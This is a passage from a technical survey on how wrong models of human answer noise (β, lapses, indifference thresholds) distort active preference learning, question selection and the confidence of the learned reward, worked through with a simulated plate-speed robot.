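Suppose a robot pools answers from two people at these extremes. At a reward difference of 0.5, their combined answers look like those of one person with a β of 1.46. At a difference of 3, they look like those of a person with a β of 0.72, because nearly all the mistakes on easy questions come from the noisier person. Pooling therefore makes large differences look too small relative to small ones, much as lapses would, even if neither person lapses.

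**When comparing takes effort.** The noise can vary by question too. Xing proposes a model based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of the information they need to make it. The log-odds of an answer are

default + attention × reward difference

Attention plays the role of β, but it differs from question to question and falls as the information takes more effort to process. The default is what the person tends to choose without looking closely, including any effects of order or format. When a comparison is not worth the effort, attention is close to zero and the default determines the answer. The theory motivates this formula but yields it exactly only under additional conditions, so Xing treats it as an assumption.

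The model separates two reasons for a nearly even split of answers. The options may be close in value, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice, such as when the other is a fluent answer with a subtle error. A reward difference of 0.3 with attention of 1 and a difference of 3 with attention of 0.1 both give a 57% majority. Under the logistic model, both majorities imply a small reward difference, and comparisons alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

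This can put the options in the wrong order even if the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. People easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to notice. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. A logistic model fitted to equal numbers of all three questions gives A a reward of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. It ranks B first because it treats the large majority for B over C as a sign of a large difference in reward. If the robot asked about A and B three times as often as about each of the other pairs, A would come first. An acquisition rule can therefore change the ranking by changing the mix of questions.

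No set of rewards can reproduce those three percentages under the logistic model, because the model requires the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A to add up to zero, and here they add up to 2. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more extreme case with four answers in two groups. The average log-odds favour one group, but the fitted model assigns the other group a higher average reward.

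Xing looked for such cycles in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). After allowing for chance, the logistic model lost only about 0.0013 bits per comparison. The cause is uncertain, since pooling different voters and prompts can produce cycles even when voters pay attention. The excess over chance was largest for coding questions but absent for mathematical ones, which also take effort to judge.

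**Errors that depend on the options.** *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, by De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, addresses context effects, in which the way people contrast the available options affects their choice. Their model, based on cognitive science, produced significantly better inferences from human data than existing variants of Bradley–Terry, both on fixed datasets and with actively chosen questions.

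An error can also stay with an option from one comparison to the next. Benavoli simulated a person choosing between room temperatures and gave each temperature one random error, such as a draught might cause, which applied to every comparison involving that temperature. A probit model that treated the answers as independent fitted these errors as preferences, and its estimates were far too confident. Such errors mostly reverse close comparisons, and repeating a comparison does not average them out.

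### Experiments with the wrong curve

Two recent sets of experiments changed the link function, which maps reward difference to choice probability, while the learners still assumed a logistic one.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The simulated judge used either a logistic link or a linear one, in which the choice probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 100%, beyond which the judge never makes a mistake. The table shows the average final return, which is the total reward the robot earned in an episode.

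| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG (assumes logistic) | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO (assumes logistic) | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy (assumes no link) | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Sign-SZPO (assumes no link) | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG uses the assumed link to estimate how much better one policy is than another. It was the best method when the link was correct, but when the link was wrong it lost 22% of its return on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper. Sign-SZPO relies only on which policy won, and it lost less than 3% on each.

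The mismatch may not explain all of ZPG's loss. The evolution strategy also lost 22% on Hopper, although it assumes no link function, so the linear judge may have given less useful answers in some cases. Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's loss to training steps in the right direction but of the wrong size. But each step used only one comparison, which cannot show how large a difference is.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) varied the mismatch gradually. The true link was the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other shifted right by s. This is again the curve that forced ties produce, so the experiment also tests the effect of an indifference threshold. With s = 0 the link is logistic. At the largest shift, s = 1.5, its steepness at a tie is 1% of the logistic value, and annotators answer close questions almost at random.

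Kallus trained small neural networks on 1,000 simulated comparisons and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. All the methods did well when the link was logistic, but DPO got worse as the shift grew. A method that estimates the link along with the policy declined only slightly, which suggests that the flatter curve made the answers less informative but that most of DPO's decline came from assuming the wrong link.

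The same pattern appeared when Kallus trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on comparisons for 5,000 prompts. A separate reward model supplied the true rewards, so the experiment did not test whether human annotators have a link like this. It had only four repetitions, and Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively. The largest shift, a threshold of 1.5, is also extreme. The reward differences had a standard deviation of 1, so if they were roughly bell-shaped, that threshold would turn about 87% of the questions into near coin flips.

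## How the assumed noise model decides which questions are asked

So far, errors in the noise model have mostly caused problems when the robot interpreted answers. An active learner also uses the model before asking a question, to predict how much it would learn from each one available.

Ghosal and colleagues separated these two uses in a simulation where the robot could request a demonstration, a comparison or a stop signal. The simulated person's β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stop signals. Four versions of the robot covered every combination of using the true values or a default of 1 to choose requests and to interpret responses. Choosing requests with the true values was particularly important in this case, because the default greatly underestimated how reliable comparisons were. In another case, where demonstrations were the most reliable and the default was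 too high for all three types, the β used for interpretation had a significant effect.

When all three types of request had the same β, the best type also depended on its value. Demonstrations were most informative when the person was reliable, but comparisons were better when the person was noisy. A demonstration is a choice among all possible routes, so a noisy person will often pick one that reveals little about the reward. With a comparison, the robot can limit the choice to two routes that would reveal a lot.

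### Identical options and balanced options

A robot may predict a 50–50 answer because the two options are almost identical, as with 5.1 and 4.9 m/s. Such a question is a near tie for every user and teaches the robot very little. The robot may also predict 50–50 when the options are very different, because its current estimate is evenly split over which one the user prefers. The question "9 or 1?" splits the plate robot's initial candidates evenly, but most users would find it easy, and the answer would rule out about half of the candidates.

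A balanced question can be useful even if the person values both options equally. A user whose favourite speed is 5 m/s has no preference between 9 and 1 m/s, or between 5.1 and 4.9. But if the favourite were 5.25, the reward difference would be 1 for the first question and only 0.025 for the second. Repeated answers to "9 or 1?" would therefore locate the favourite much more precisely than repeated answers to "5.1 or 4.9?".

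Fisher information measures this sensitivity. For a logistic model with β = 1 and one unknown weight, the formula given by Liu and colleagues reduces to

information from one answer = p(1 − p) × (feature contrast)²

where p is the probability of picking the first option, and the feature contrast is how much the reward difference changes when the unknown weight changes by 1. The contrast is 4 for "9 or 1?" and 0.1 for "5.1 or 4.9?". For the user who favours 5, p is 1/2 in both cases, so the first question is 1,600 times as informative.

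A question with a large contrast is of little use if the robot can already predict the answer. If the user favours 8 m/s, "9 or 1?" is so easy to answer that p(1 − p) is almost zero. Once the robot's estimate of the favourite is near 8 m/s, "10 or 6?" is a better question, because both speeds are equally far from the estimate.

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, turned this idea into a rule that selects a pair whose two possible answers are equally likely under current beliefs, and whose items differ along the direction in which those beliefs are most spread out. They prove a lower bound on the information gained from such a question. The bound rises with the product of that spread and the assumed noise coefficient, up to 1 bit. A higher coefficient means a more reliable person, so assuming greater reliability raises the bound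 in the same way as being more uncertain about the reward.

### Why volume removal can favour identical options

Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options achieves the highest possible score for volume removal.

With two options, the average probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The score is 1 minus the sum of their squares, so it is highest, at 1/2, when both probabilities are 50%. If the options are identical, every candidate reward gives each answer a probability of 50%, so the question gets the maximum score. With K options, the maximum is 1 − 1/K, and identical options reach it because each answer has probability 1/K.

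The plate robot would therefore give "5 or 5?" the top score. Either answer would remove half the weight of every candidate, but rescaling would then restore exactly the beliefs the robot had before. The much better question "9 or 1?" would score no higher.

Engineers had nevertheless used volume removal successfully. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search for the best question often stops at a local maximum, where the question may be more informative than the one at the global maximum.

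Predictive entropy has the same flaw, which Houlsby and colleagues trace to maximum entropy sampling, a method statisticians developed for measurements with the same amount of noise everywhere. Such noise lowers the value of every measurement equally, so the score can omit it. In comparisons, the noise depends on the question. A learner that ignores this may keep asking questions near the boundary between the two answers, where the answers are noisiest.

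### The learner's uncertainty minus the person's

Expected information gain avoids the flaw by subtracting the person's uncertainty from the robot's. For "5 or 5?", both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible score. For "9 or 1?", the robot's uncertainty is also 1 bit, but the person's is only about 0.07 bits on average, so the gain is about 0.93 bits. The rule therefore favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give confidently, without needing a separate bonus for easy questions.

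The robot has to calculate the person's uncertainty from the assumed noise model, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of this model limits their approach. Identical options still score zero at any β, but an inaccurate model can give the wrong score to options that are almost identical.

### How a wrong β removes the protection

Suppose the robot can ask about either of two pairs of options. The reward difference is +0.2 or −0.2 in pair A and +2 or −2 in pair B, and the robot considers each sign equally likely. The table shows the expected information gain in nats (0.69 nats equal 1 bit).

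| Assumed β | Pair A | Pair B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 66 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.15 |

If the person's β is 1, the top row is correct and pair B is far better. A robot that assumes β = 20 still ranks B first, but only narrowly. It expects the person to judge pair A correctly 98% of the time, when the true figure is 55%.

A small change in the robot's beliefs can now reverse the ranking. Suppose the robot becomes 75% sure of the sign in pair B. If it assumes β = 20, its predicted gain from B falls to 0.56 nats, so it asks about A instead. With the true β of 1, B would still yield 0.25 nats, about 50 times as much as A, which is almost the least useful question available. Over many rounds, such choices can also distort the reward estimate, a problem that *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active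 learning bias* (2022) examines.

The assumed β can also affect when the robot stops asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and prove that the robot should stop when the result is negative for every question. If the penalty is 0.01 nats per question and only questions like A remain, a robot that assumes β = 1 stops, while one that assumes β = 20 continues.

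**The small-signal formula.** When β times the reward difference is small, the choice probability is approximately 1/2 + β × difference / 4. Its variance across the candidate rewards is therefore β²/16 times the variance of the reward difference. For an answer that is close to 50–50, the information gain in nats is about twice the variance of the choice probability, so

expected information gain ≈ β² × variance of the reward difference / 8

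For pair A with β = 1, this gives 0.04/8 = 0.005 nats, as in the table. For pair B it gives 0.5 instead of 0.33, because the differences are too large for the approximation. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) derives related approximations for models with many unknowns.

Because β is squared, a robot that assumes five times the true value overestimates the information in a near-tie question by a factor of about 25, as long as the approximation holds. It cannot overestimate the information in an easy question nearly as much, because a two-way answer provides at most 0.69 nats, so the gap between A and B closes as the assumed β rises.

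Under this formula, a wrong β does not affect the ranking if every available question has a small enough reward difference, because the same β² then multiplies all the scores. The ranking changes when the available questions include both near ties and questions that are already close to the limit.

Learning the reward scale, instead of fixing it, also gives some protection. Once the learned rewards have shrunk enough to compensate for an assumed β that is too high, the scores used to choose questions are correct. But early in learning, the prior largely determines the scale, and some designers fix it permanently.

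An error in the shape of the curve has a similar effect near a tie. The true information is the predicted amount multiplied by the square of the ratio of the true slope to the assumed slope. This is 92% of the predicted information for the earlier user who lapses 4% of the time, but only 31% for the indifferent user who flips a coin at 67% of exact ties, even if the robot has the right β for clear choices.

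### What recent acquisition rules assume about noise

Canal and colleagues consider three ways a person's reliability might depend on how far apart the options are. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, propose another. They argue that people struggle to compare options that are nearly identical or that have little in common. In their model, the typical error in judging an option grows with the square of its distance from the person's ideal.

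The table shows which question centred on 5 m/s would have the highest expected information gain under each of the four assumptions. It uses the plate robot at the start, when its four candidates are equally likely, and counts one metre per second as one unit of distance.

| Assumed noise | Preferred question (m/s) |
|---|---|
| β is the same for every pair | 10 or 0 |
| β is inversely proportional to the distance between the options | No preference |
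| β falls exponentially with that distance | 5.25 or 4.75 |
| Errors grow with squared distance from the person's favourite | 6.7 or 3.3 |

The robot has the same beliefs and acquisition rule in every row, yet the question it selects ranges from a comparison of the two most extreme speeds to a comparison of two that are almost identical. A designer who has not measured how people respond to such pairs is therefore choosing the questions based on an untested assumption about human noise.

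**A known logistic curve.** Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, deliberately seek out near ties. Their greedy rule computes a confidence interval for each pair's reward difference and picks the pair with the highest value of

half-width of the interval − size of the estimated difference

For example, a pair estimated at 0.1 ± 0.4 scores 0.3, while one estimated at 1.5 ± 1.2 scores −0.3. The second estimate is less precise, but it already identifies the better option.

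This differs from the advice to ask easy questions because the goal is different. Zhao and Jun want to predict the preferred option correctly for every pair, so they have to ask about the close ones too. They analyse a case in which answers about one pair reveal nothing about the others. Suppose there are 100 such pairs, 99 with a reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is about 200 answers, compared with 10,000 for a rule that considers only the width of the interval.

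The analysis assumes that the logistic curve is correct and that no pair is exactly tied. If people instead choose at random whenever the difference is 0.1 or less, the interval for the close pair will usually continue to include zero. Once the robot has settled the other pairs, the rule could use all the remaining questions on this pair and get only random answers.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also relies on the logistic curve. It calculates upper confidence bounds on the probability that one chatbot answer beats another, and uses them to choose which answers to compare.

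**Win rates without an assumed curve.** Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, want to find the best language model for each prompt. They estimate directly how often one model beats another and sample each pair in proportion to

win probability × (1 − win probability)

A pair with a 50% win rate gets a weight of 0.25 and one with a 90% win rate gets 0.09, so the algorithm samples the first pair nearly three times as often. The weights do not depend on a logistic curve, so a wrong β cannot distort them. Roy and colleagues also correct for errors in the Bradley–Terry model when they use the answers to choose a language model.

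But a pair can get a high weight either because the algorithm knows little about it or because annotators find it hard to judge. If thousands of answers have shown that a pair is evenly matched, it still gets the maximum weight, whereas expected information gain would give it almost none.

**Noise that depends on attention or the annotator.** Merker and colleagues let the robot tell the person which features to focus on. The robot then sets β to zero for all other features, both when choosing the question and when interpreting the answer. If it asks a user to consider only how close the coffee mug comes to a person, its score for each question ignores the mug's distance from a laptop, so the options it shows may differ in that distance too. If the user still cares about the laptop when answering, the robot will attribute the whole choice to the distance from the person. The simulated users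 in their experiments followed the instruction perfectly.

Other methods choose the annotator along with the question. Liu and colleagues describe rules that give each annotator a separate β and score every combination of question and annotator. By the small-signal formula, an annotator with twice the β provides four times as much information about a near tie, so a robot that overestimates an annotator's β may send that person the hardest questions.

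In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), users report how confident they are in their choices between vibration patterns, and the method weights each answer accordingly. This can correct the weight of an answer, but it can't change the question that was asked, because users report their confidence only afterward.

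## Why questions near ties can amplify the error

When the noise model is wrong, the choice of questions helps determine which reward the robot learns.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* uses the term active learning bias for the extra error that arises when the data a learner chooses do not represent the cases it will later face, and illustrates the cause with a simple curve. Suppose that y = x², and a statistician fits a straight line through the origin. Data from different parts of the range give different lines, and each fits badly elsewhere. A statistician who fits a multiple of x² can use the same lopsided data safely, because one curve fits everywhere.

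A robot with the wrong noise model has the same problem as the statistician with the straight line. Its pseudo-true reward is the best overall fit across the questions it asked, so a different mix of questions leads to a different reward.

### Errors that cancel until the mix changes

When a robot fits a logistic model to unlimited answers, the learned weights satisfy this condition for every feature:

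average of (true probability − predicted probability) × feature difference = 0

The average is over the questions asked, and both probabilities are for picking the first option. To find out whether the true weights satisfy the condition, put them into the robot's model and calculate

exposure = average of (answer-probability error × feature difference)

If the exposure is zero, the robot learns the true weights even though its model of the answers is wrong.

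Suppose the plate robot's user has a favourite speed of 6 m/s and a β of 0.5, but the robot assumes β = 1. When asked "6 or 4?", the user picks the faster speed 62% of the time, while the model predicts 73% for a user with this favourite. For "8 or 6?", the user picks the faster speed 38% of the time, and the model predicts 27%. The errors are −0.109 and +0.109. Both questions have a contrast of 1, so if the robot asks them equally often, the exposure is zero and the estimate converges on 6 m/s.

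The user and the model are the same as before, but the robot now asks "6 or 4?" three times as often as "8 or 6?". The exposure is then −0.054, and the estimate converges on 5.7 m/s.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* states this identity for language models that stand in for human judges, where the error is the difference between the judge's probability and the human's. If a question becomes k times as common in the new mix, then

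new exposure = old exposure + average over the old mix of (k − 1) × error × feature difference

The paper also shows how far the learned weights move. With one unknown, the shift is approximately the exposure divided by the average of p(1 − p) × contrast², where p is the predicted probability. In the example, this is −0.054/0.197, or about −0.28 m/s. The exact shift is −0.27 m/s, which differs slightly because the exact formula averages the denominator over the path from the true weights to the learned ones.

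Even a judge calibrated beforehand can bias the learned reward. Its 70% predictions can be right 70% of the time overall while it is too generous to long answers and too harsh on short ones. These errors cancel out in the calibration check but still increase the learned reward's weight on length.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the squared error of a learned model's predictions into three parts:

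- the error of the best model available in the assumed class
- the squared difference between the learned model and that best model
- twice the average product of these two discrepancies, which can be positive or negative

Suppose the robot asks only "6 or 4?" and converges on 5.5 m/s, but must later predict answers to "6 or 4?" and "8 or 6?" equally often. The three parts are then about 0.012, 0.010 and −0.002, for a total of 0.019. On "6 or 4?" the two discrepancies cancel, and the robot predicts the correct 62%. On "8 or 6?" they add up, and it predicts 18% instead of the correct 38%. A lopsided set of questions can therefore reduce the effect of a wrong model on some questions while increasing it on others.

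### Adaptive questions under a correct model

Market researchers use similar methods to find out how much buyers value each feature of a product, and they have debated whether choosing questions in response to earlier answers is enough to bias the result.

In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2005) studied a popular method that asks how strongly a person prefers one product to another and picks pairs that seem nearly equal in value. They simulated 1,000 respondents whose answers contained only random errors. On average, a feature worth 10 was estimated at 11.8, and one worth 100 at 111.6. When they kept the same questions but drew new errors for the answers, the bias was no longer significant.

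They attribute the bias to a winner's curse, in which a pair that looks unusually well balanced often looks that way because of an error. Suppose two features are each worth 10, and the first question is how much more one is worth than the other. An error makes the answer 2 instead of 0. The next question is about the feature that seems less valuable, and the answer is 10, which is correct. The estimate for the other feature is therefore 12. The first error is equally likely to favour either feature, so over many surveys the average estimate for each is 11.

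In reply, Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, argued that adaptive selection makes no difference to a Bayesian analysis once the data are in. The probability of a whole session is a product of two kinds of factor:

P(question | earlier questions and answers) × P(answer | question, reward)

The first factor describes the selection rule. It is the same for every candidate reward because the robot chooses each question using only what it has already seen, so it cancels when the robot rescales its probabilities to total 100%.

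Both sides can be right because they measure different things. Hauser and Toubia fixed the true values and averaged the estimates over many imaginary surveys. The Bayesian argument is about what to believe after one survey. If the prior and the noise model are both correct, 80% of the statements the robot makes with 80% confidence will be true, however it chose its questions.

According to *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020), adaptive selection is harmless if the first questions don't depend on the person's unrecorded earlier choices and the analysis uses all the data. A robot that uses a preliminary survey to pick its questions but leaves the survey out of the update breaks the second condition. In the paper's simulations, the bias from a bad start shrank as each person made more choices.

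Hauser and Toubia found no apparent bias from adaptive selection when questions asked only which option is better, as in the plate example. But they found a large bias when respondents had different values and a single regression pooled all their answers to the original adaptive method's questions. Those estimates were 41% lower than estimates from a fixed set of questions. The regression wrongly assumed that everyone had the same values, and the adaptive method had asked each person mostly about the features that person valued less.

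Adaptive selection thus biases the learned reward through the wrong model of human noise. The selection rule still cancels out of the robot's calculation, but the model's error in P(answer | question, reward) varies by question, and the rule determines how often each error occurs.

### A pull towards earlier questions

Near ties, the selection rule and the wrong model can reinforce each other. Suppose the plate robot always offers two speeds, 1 m/s above and 1 m/s below its current estimate. If it estimates 5 m/s, it asks "6 or 4?", and if it estimates 5.5, it asks "6.5 or 4.5?". The reward difference is the user's favourite speed minus the midpoint of the question. That midpoint is the robot's estimate, so the robot always predicts a 50–50 answer, and uncertainty sampling selects questions with that prediction.

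The following calculation is an approximation for small errors, worked out for this example. Close to a tie, both the true choice curve and the assumed one are nearly straight lines through 50%. A robot that fits its straight line to all the answers so far gets

estimate = average midpoint + (4 / assumed β) × (share of answers for the faster speed − 1/2)

The user's answers depend on the true slope. Let r be the slope ratio, which for a logistic user is the true β divided by the assumed β. Apart from chance variation in the answers, the estimate is then

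estimate = r × favourite speed + (1 − r) × average midpoint

If the robot assumes the right β, r is 1 and the midpoints have no effect. If it assumes too high a β, its estimate falls between the user's favourite speed and the midpoint of the speeds it asked about. With r = 1/2 and a favourite of 6 m/s, the two questions in the original example give estimates of 5.5 and 7 m/s.

The designer determines the average midpoint of a fixed set of questions, but when a robot chooses questions adaptively, the average midpoint depends on its earlier estimates. If unlucky early answers make the estimate too low, the next questions are centred too low as well, and the robot treats the answers to them as partial confirmation of its estimate.

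Since each new midpoint is the latest estimate, the formula simplifies so that after answer number t, the robot moves its estimate by 2/(assumed β × t), up if the user picked the faster speed and down otherwise. On average, this removes a fraction r/t of the remaining error, so the tenth answer removes 10% of it with the right β and 6.7% with a β that is 50% too high.

### How confidence outruns accuracy

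The robot does not know that its corrections are too small. By its own model, each answer to a predicted tie adds the same amount of information, so after n answers it reports a variance of

reported variance = 4 / (n × assumed β²)

The shrinking steps make this an example of the Robbins–Monro process, a method from 1951 for finding the level of some quantity at which an average response reaches a target. Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *Two Approximations to the Robbins-Monro Process*, analysed how fast the process settles. For the plate robot, their formula implies that if r is greater than 1/2, in the long run

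true variance = reported variance / (2r − 1)

The table applies this to several errors in the noise model. The robot calculates an interval that, by its estimate, has a 95% chance of containing the favourite speed, and the last column shows how often the interval does contain it.

| Error in the noise model | Slope ratio r | True variance ÷ reported variance | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
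| Assumed β is half the true value | 2 | 0.33 | 99.9% |
| None | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| User lapses 10% of the time | 0.9 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Assumed β is 25% too high | 0.8 | 1.67 | 87% |
| Assumed β is 50% too high | 0.67 | 3 | 74% |
| User flips a coin at 67% of exact ties | 0.56 | 9 | 49% |

When the assumed β is 50% too high, most of the harm is overconfidence. Suppose the user's β is 1 and the robot has asked 100 questions. If the robot assumes β is 1.5, its actual standard error is about 0.21 m/s, barely above the 0.20 m/s it would have with the correct β, but it reports 0.13 m/s.

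These are long-run figures, and convergence to them is slow when r is close to 1/2. After 100 answers, coverage is still about 78% when β is 50% too high, and about 66% for the user who flips a coin on most ties.

Early mistakes fade in proportion to n^(−r), where n is the number of questions and r is the slope ratio, while the robot's reported standard error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). The robot therefore becomes steadily more overconfident when r is less than 1/2, because early mistakes fade more slowly than the reported standard error, whereas they fade faster when r is greater than 1/2. For example, if the assumed β is four times too high, going from 10 questions to 1,000 reduces the reported standard error by a factor of 10 but the typical error by a factor of only about 3.

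The original user has a β of 0.5 and the robot assumes 1, so the true β is exactly 1/2 of the assumed one. In this case, the ratio of true to reported variance grows with the logarithm of n, the number of answers. The true variance is nearly 6 times the reported variance after 100 answers and about 8 times after 1,000.

The step size gives another reason to guess β low. An assumed β that is too low makes the step size too large, and Hodges and Lehmann would rather err in that direction because the variance rises only slowly as the step size goes above its best value. Halving β makes the robot need about a third more questions for the same accuracy, and assuming a β that is 50% too high has the same effect in the long run. But the robot with the low β overstates its uncertainty, and doubling β would bring r down to 1/2. This supports Ghosal and colleagues' advice to guess low. It also applies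 to questions that the robot chooses itself, which their gridworlds did not test. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* likewise reports less active learning bias when the model assumes noisier answers.

The straight-line approximation is the weak point of this calculation. Hodges and Lehmann knew of only one sampling experiment that tested it, and the results agreed with the approximation reasonably well even though the true curve looked far from straight. The calculation also assumes that the robot keeps β and the reward's scale fixed. A robot that learns the scale can correct the slope ratio, but it learns little about how steep the curve is if all its questions are close to ties.

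### Inside an indifference threshold

If the user cannot tell close options apart at all, the true curve is flat around the tie, so r is 0 and the answers no longer correct the estimate.

Suppose the user's favourite speed is 6 m/s and their indifference threshold is 1. Once the robot's estimate is between 5 and 7 m/s, the reward difference in every question is less than 1, so the user picks either option with equal probability. Suppose also that the robot assumes β = 1 and its estimate is 5.3 m/s after 100 answers. Each later answer changes the estimate so little that, even if the robot asks questions forever, the estimate drifts randomly by only about 0.2 m/s in total. After 10,000 answers the estimate is probably still near 5.3 m/s, but the reported standard error has fallen to 0.02 m/s, so the estimate is wrong by about 35 reported standard errors.

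If the estimate drifts below 5 or above 7, real preferences push it back. The error therefore stays within roughly the width of the flat region, but the robot's confidence becomes badly miscalibrated.

The width of that region depends on how different the options are. For "7 or 5?", the reward difference is the favourite speed minus 6. For "10 or 2?", which has the same midpoint, the difference is four times as large, so the user notices it whenever their favourite speed is more than 0.25 m/s from the midpoint. Asking balanced questions about very different options limits the damage from an indifference threshold, if people can compare such options as reliably as similar ones.

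### Errors that near ties resist

Asking questions near a tie can also protect the robot from a wrong model. This is clearest for lapses, which do most of their damage on easy questions. Near a tie, a 10% lapse rate only makes the curve 10% flatter and does not move the tie, because a random answer favours neither speed. Each lapse also has a limited effect. With an assumed β of 1, a lapse on the twentieth question moves the estimate 0.1 m/s in the wrong direction.

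A wrong β, a probit curve and a random lapse all leave the choice probability at an exact tie at 50%, so they create no error in the answer probability there, whatever the feature difference. A mistake that moves the 50% point does create an error at a tie. For example, if the robot always shows the faster speed first to the earlier user who leans towards the first option, the process settles at 6.4 m/s instead of 6, and further questions only make the robot more confident in the wrong speed.

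Adaptive questions can also correct a bias that a fixed set of questions would make permanent. With r = 1/2, a robot that keeps asking "6 or 4?" converges on 5.5 m/s. An adaptive robot switches to "6.5 or 4.5?" when its estimate reaches 5.5, and the new answers push the estimate up again. As long as r is above 0 and the 50% point is in the right place, the estimate eventually reaches 6 m/s.

This depends on the answers influencing later questions. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* explains that in Bayesian linear regression with a fixed noise level, the most informative next measurement does not depend on the results so far. The learner could therefore choose all its measurements in advance, and the results would not correct any imbalance among them.

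Wu (1983), in *Efficient Model-Based Sequential Designs for Sensitivity Experiments*, found a similar robustness in a method for testing materials and explosives. The method fits a logistic curve to all the results so far and runs the next test at the level where the curve predicts the target probability, such as 50%. Wu showed that, to a linear approximation, this is equivalent to a Robbins–Monro process that estimates the slope as it goes and assumes no particular curve. In simulations with 12 to 35 tests, the method was not sensitive to the assumed curve when the target was 50% or 75%.

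According to Wu, this happens because the usual curves are almost identical between 20% and 80% once they have the same position and steepness. Wu does not recommend the method for extreme targets unless there is good reason to trust the curve. The usual curves all rise steadily through 50%, so the finding gives no reason to expect the same result for users with an indifference threshold.

### Rewards with several features

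When the reward has several features, the robot has to learn their relative weights, or the direction of the weight vector. Li and Duan proved in 1989 that a model with the wrong choice curve can still recover this direction if the questions are suitably symmetric. The learned weights then differ from the true ones only in scale.

The condition is that among questions with the same true reward difference, the average feature difference is proportional to that reward difference. This holds if the feature differences have an elliptical distribution centered at zero, such as a bell-shaped one.

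For a logistic fit, the proof uses the convexity of the loss. The user's answer depends only on the true reward difference. If the robot's predictions also depend on other variation in the feature differences, replacing each prediction with its average over questions that have the same true reward difference improves the fit. Under the symmetry condition, some multiple of the true weights predicts exactly these averages, so the best fit must be a multiple of the true weights.

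The plate robot cannot meet this condition if it learns both its weights. Its features are v/2 and −v²/4, so the ratio between the two feature differences in any question depends only on the midpoint of the two speeds. That midpoint has to lie between 0 and 10 m/s, but an elliptical cloud of feature differences would also need questions with negative midpoints. Suppose the user favours 6 m/s, has a β of 1 and lapses 10% of the time. If the robot asks "6 or 4?" and "8 or 6?", whose midpoints are equally far from 6, it learns the right favourite. If it asks "6 or 4?" and "10 or 8?", it learns a favourite of 6.1 m/s, because the lapses shrink its estimate of the larger reward difference more. The coffee robot that learned a ratio of 8 instead of 12 had the same problem, because each of its questions tested a single feature.

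An acquisition rule need not preserve the symmetry. The available pairs rarely form an ellipse to begin with, and expected information gain favours pairs that are far apart in the direction the robot is most uncertain about. Even if the pool of questions is symmetric, the theorem may no longer apply once the robot starts choosing among them.

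## What simulations and user studies have measured

The calculations in the last section predict that asking about near ties can amplify some errors in the noise model and suppress others. Experiments comparing active with random questions have had similarly mixed results. They also differ in which part of the human model was wrong, and often it was a part other than the noise model.

### Gambles and the wrong theory of value

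Active questions did clearly worse than random ones in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. A simulated person either accepts a gamble, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10, or declines it and gets nothing. The learner asks 100 questions, chosen from 200 randomly generated gambles. It assumes expected utility theory, with a single unknown, α, between 0 and 1:

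value of gamble = P(win) × gain^α − P(lose) × loss^α

The simulated person instead follows cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people distort probabilities and give losses extra weight. In the even $10 gamble, the two terms of the learner's formula cancel, so the learner predicts the person will accept half the time, whatever α is. Someone who counts each dollar lost as 1.5 dollars, but is otherwise accurate, would accept only about 8% of the time, which no value of α can fit.

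The researchers ran 1,000 simulations and scored the learner on the log probability it gave to answers about all 200 gambles. When the simulated person followed expected utility theory, the learner reached nearly the best possible score with both active and random questions, and reached it faster with active ones. When the person followed prospect theory, active questions led to systematically worse scores than random ones.

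The harm in this comparison came from the wrong theory of value. The noise model was correct, since the person and the learner both used a logistic curve with β = 1.

When the researchers then lowered the assumed β to 0.1 and left the true β at 1, active questions did less harm. This seems to support guessing low, but the score may explain part of the improvement, because log probability heavily penalises confident mistakes and a learner that assumes β = 0.1 makes few confident predictions.

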